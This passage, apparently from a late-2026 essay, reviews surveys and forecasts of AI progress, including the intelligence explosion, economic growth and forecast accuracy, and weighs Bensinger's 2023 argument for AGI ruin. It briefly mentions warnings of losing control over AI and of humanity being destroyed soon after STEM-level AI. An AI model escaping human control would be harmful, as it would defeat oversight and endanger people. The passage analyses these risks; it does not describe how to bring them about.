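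Access to records of how customers use AI is also limited. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few laboratories hold most of the data, and that their published analyses often answer the laboratories' own questions. Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude's users, but its own staff collected the data.

METR had unusually full access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers therefore cannot check how well that evidence supports the conclusions. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even METR's and Anthropic's researchers, who had seen it, were very unsure how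 to put it together.

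## Forecasts and expert surveys, and how they have fared

Company records are not yet enough to show how fast AI will change science, so people who have to plan for it rely partly on experts' forecasts. Most of these forecasts are about when human-level AI will arrive. Researchers have asked much less often about what happens afterwards, which is the subject of Bensinger's claim.

### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

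*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early survey of experts. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by some date between 2040 and 2050, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later.

AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI venues, but only about 300 answered each question about speed. They answered these questions on the assumption that unaided machines can already do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents also judged an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five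 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the median answers.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years of human-level AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people within 2 years of human-level AI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
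| Chance that the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

The medians don't show how much respondents disagreed. In 2016, half thought the intelligence explosion argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be correct, while 29% thought it likely or quite likely, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

The typical researcher therefore expects a large effect but doubts that it will come within two years. This is weaker evidence against Bensinger's view than it seems, because the two years start when machines beat people at every task, which is far beyond STEM-level AI. If AI masters science first, progress may already have sped up by then, leaving less room for another dramatic increase.

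Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the median date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Oddly, expectations about what would happen after human-level AI arrived hardly changed. Researchers may have a settled opinion, or they may be choosing round numbers because they have little evidence.

The dates also depend heavily on wording. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it is 69 years later. Statistical choices add to the uncertainty. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains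 that analysts must use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's few answers and to combine the curves.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about how soon it would happen and whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and those at companies tended to differ from academics. The interviewers sought out people who work on automating AI research, so the sample does not represent the whole field.

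### Expert panels and economists

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers. It compares their answers with those of the public and of superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and expected it in 2050 if it comes. The median superforecaster said 2047.

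That survey uses a demanding definition of AGI. AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI system could transform physics long before it met that standard in occupations such as law and estate agency.

On average, the same experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, and another 35% chance that it would be greater, like that of agriculture or even the rise of humans.

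The panel's questions have also caused confusion. The institute at first reported that experts gave a 23% probability to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would later say progress had been rapid, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would give almost the same answer as someone who sees a one-in-four chance of rapid progress.

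Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed survey of economic effects, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast American economic growth, first overall and then assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish in months or days what used to take years.

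| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, overall forecast | Growth if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% a year | 3.5% a year | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even if AI can do years of research in days, the median economist expects slower growth than the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973, which was about 4.1%. Economists most often attributed this to slow and uneven adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they disagree about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

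On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. That may understate how likely they think powerful scientific AI is, because the scenario also includes robots that can help in any home or factory. The sample is also small. About 3% of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

### What people at AI companies expect

The leaders of AI laboratories expect human-level AI much sooner. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human mental abilities, within two to three years. In November his fellow DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for AI that can do the kinds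 of mental work people typically can. This is a much lower standard than the forecasting panel's, which explains some of the gap of more than 20 years between their forecasts. Both leaders were forecasting an arrival date, which is weak evidence of how fast science would change afterwards.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, states that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress, and that there is "a real risk" of losing control. In September, Chan and colleagues wrote that some experts think full automation could come within a few years. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, had joined company scientists in that warning. By November, according to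 Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

People who expect little from AI are less likely to join an AI company or sign such a statement, so the number of signatures doesn't measure expert opinion. But company staff see new models months before anyone else, and recent events have matched their forecasts better than those of outsiders.

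### How recent forecasts have fared

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months generally took six to 18 months.

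| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, who was more optimistic than most | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
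| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | More than 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of 277 experts (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025) about the Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of them by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). That is about 6% a year if the chance was the same every year. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution within about a year of the survey. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

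Good forecasters are sometimes surprised by a 6% event, but the errors in Todd's table all go in the same direction. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so he and others often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. By his account, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers considered extreme.

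These errors are not independent, because the same new models raised several of the scores at once. Scores can also jump because a benchmark has few problems. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five.

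Other reviews are more favorable to forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But forecasters in that survey underestimated AI's performance on a computer security test by 20 percentage points. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the 352 researchers in the 2016 survey were about right overall on 32 milestones.

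Expertise has not reliably helped. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. People of all opinions are also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right.

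Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. They were therefore more wrong about what AI can do than about its effect on the whole economy. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI improved faster than people expected and the economy still barely reacted. But it is a weak test, because GDP growth seldom changes much within 18 months, so almost anyone who predicted business as usual would have been right. AI companies' revenue responds faster than GDP, and forecasters underestimated it.

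### How Bensinger's 2023 argument has fared

Bensinger expected AI research to grow with hardware, and this prediction has held up well. OpenAI found its Navier–Stokes proof by running about 10,000 agents at once, and no university could put that many mathematicians to work on a problem. He also expected AI to overtake human scientists much as it had overtaken Go players. Something similar has happened in proving theorems, but not in laboratory science.

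Bensinger wrote in his April 2023 essay for MIRI that STEM-level AI "could well be 5 years or 15" away. Five years would be April 2028, so this estimate still looks reasonable, and better than the decades he thought Christiano was betting on. He also suspected that the world already had more than enough compute for STEM-level AI in 2023, if developers knew how to use it efficiently. Nobody has tested that, because developers went on to use far more compute.

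His prediction that general reasoners would come before narrow systems able to do the same work is also untested, strictly speaking, because no AI system of either kind has matched people across a whole science or performed open-heart surgery in ordinary conditions. Evidence from smaller parts of science is mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general language model, supplied the main ideas for the new spanning tree algorithm, which supports Bensinger's prediction. But in biology, AlphaFold was predicting protein structures years before Claude could design proteins, and Claude still relied on specialist programs to do so.

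Bensinger's essay also quotes a bolder remark from 2021, when Nate Soares said he thought really good programming or theorem proving by AI would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". AI now proves theorems that generations of mathematicians failed to prove, yet the newest models still fall short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. If Soares was right, that gap should close very soon rather than last for years.

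The central prediction, that STEM-level AI would vastly outperform people almost at once, is the hardest to check, because nobody agrees on whether STEM-level AI exists yet. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* dates its invention to the moment when a developer correctly recognises that it could build such a system within a year. Bensinger thought that humanity would very likely destroy itself within five years of that moment, and plausibly within months. The record so far can be read in three ways:

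- If GPT-4 already had the mental machinery for science in 2023, which Bensinger doubted, the prediction has done badly. AI needed more than three years to solve major open problems in mathematics and has still not overtaken laboratory scientists.
- If the models of autumn 2026 are the first to have it, the prediction looks good in mathematics, and it is too early to judge the other sciences.
- If no model has it yet, because even the best ones misread laboratory data, then the prediction remains untested.

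Nobody can observe "basic mental machinery" directly, so a defender of the prediction could always say that a disappointing system lacked it. Bensinger's practical markers avoid this problem because chemists can check whether an AI system does all of their work as well as they do. If a system meets that standard but is still only about as good as chemists several years later, his prediction will have failed.
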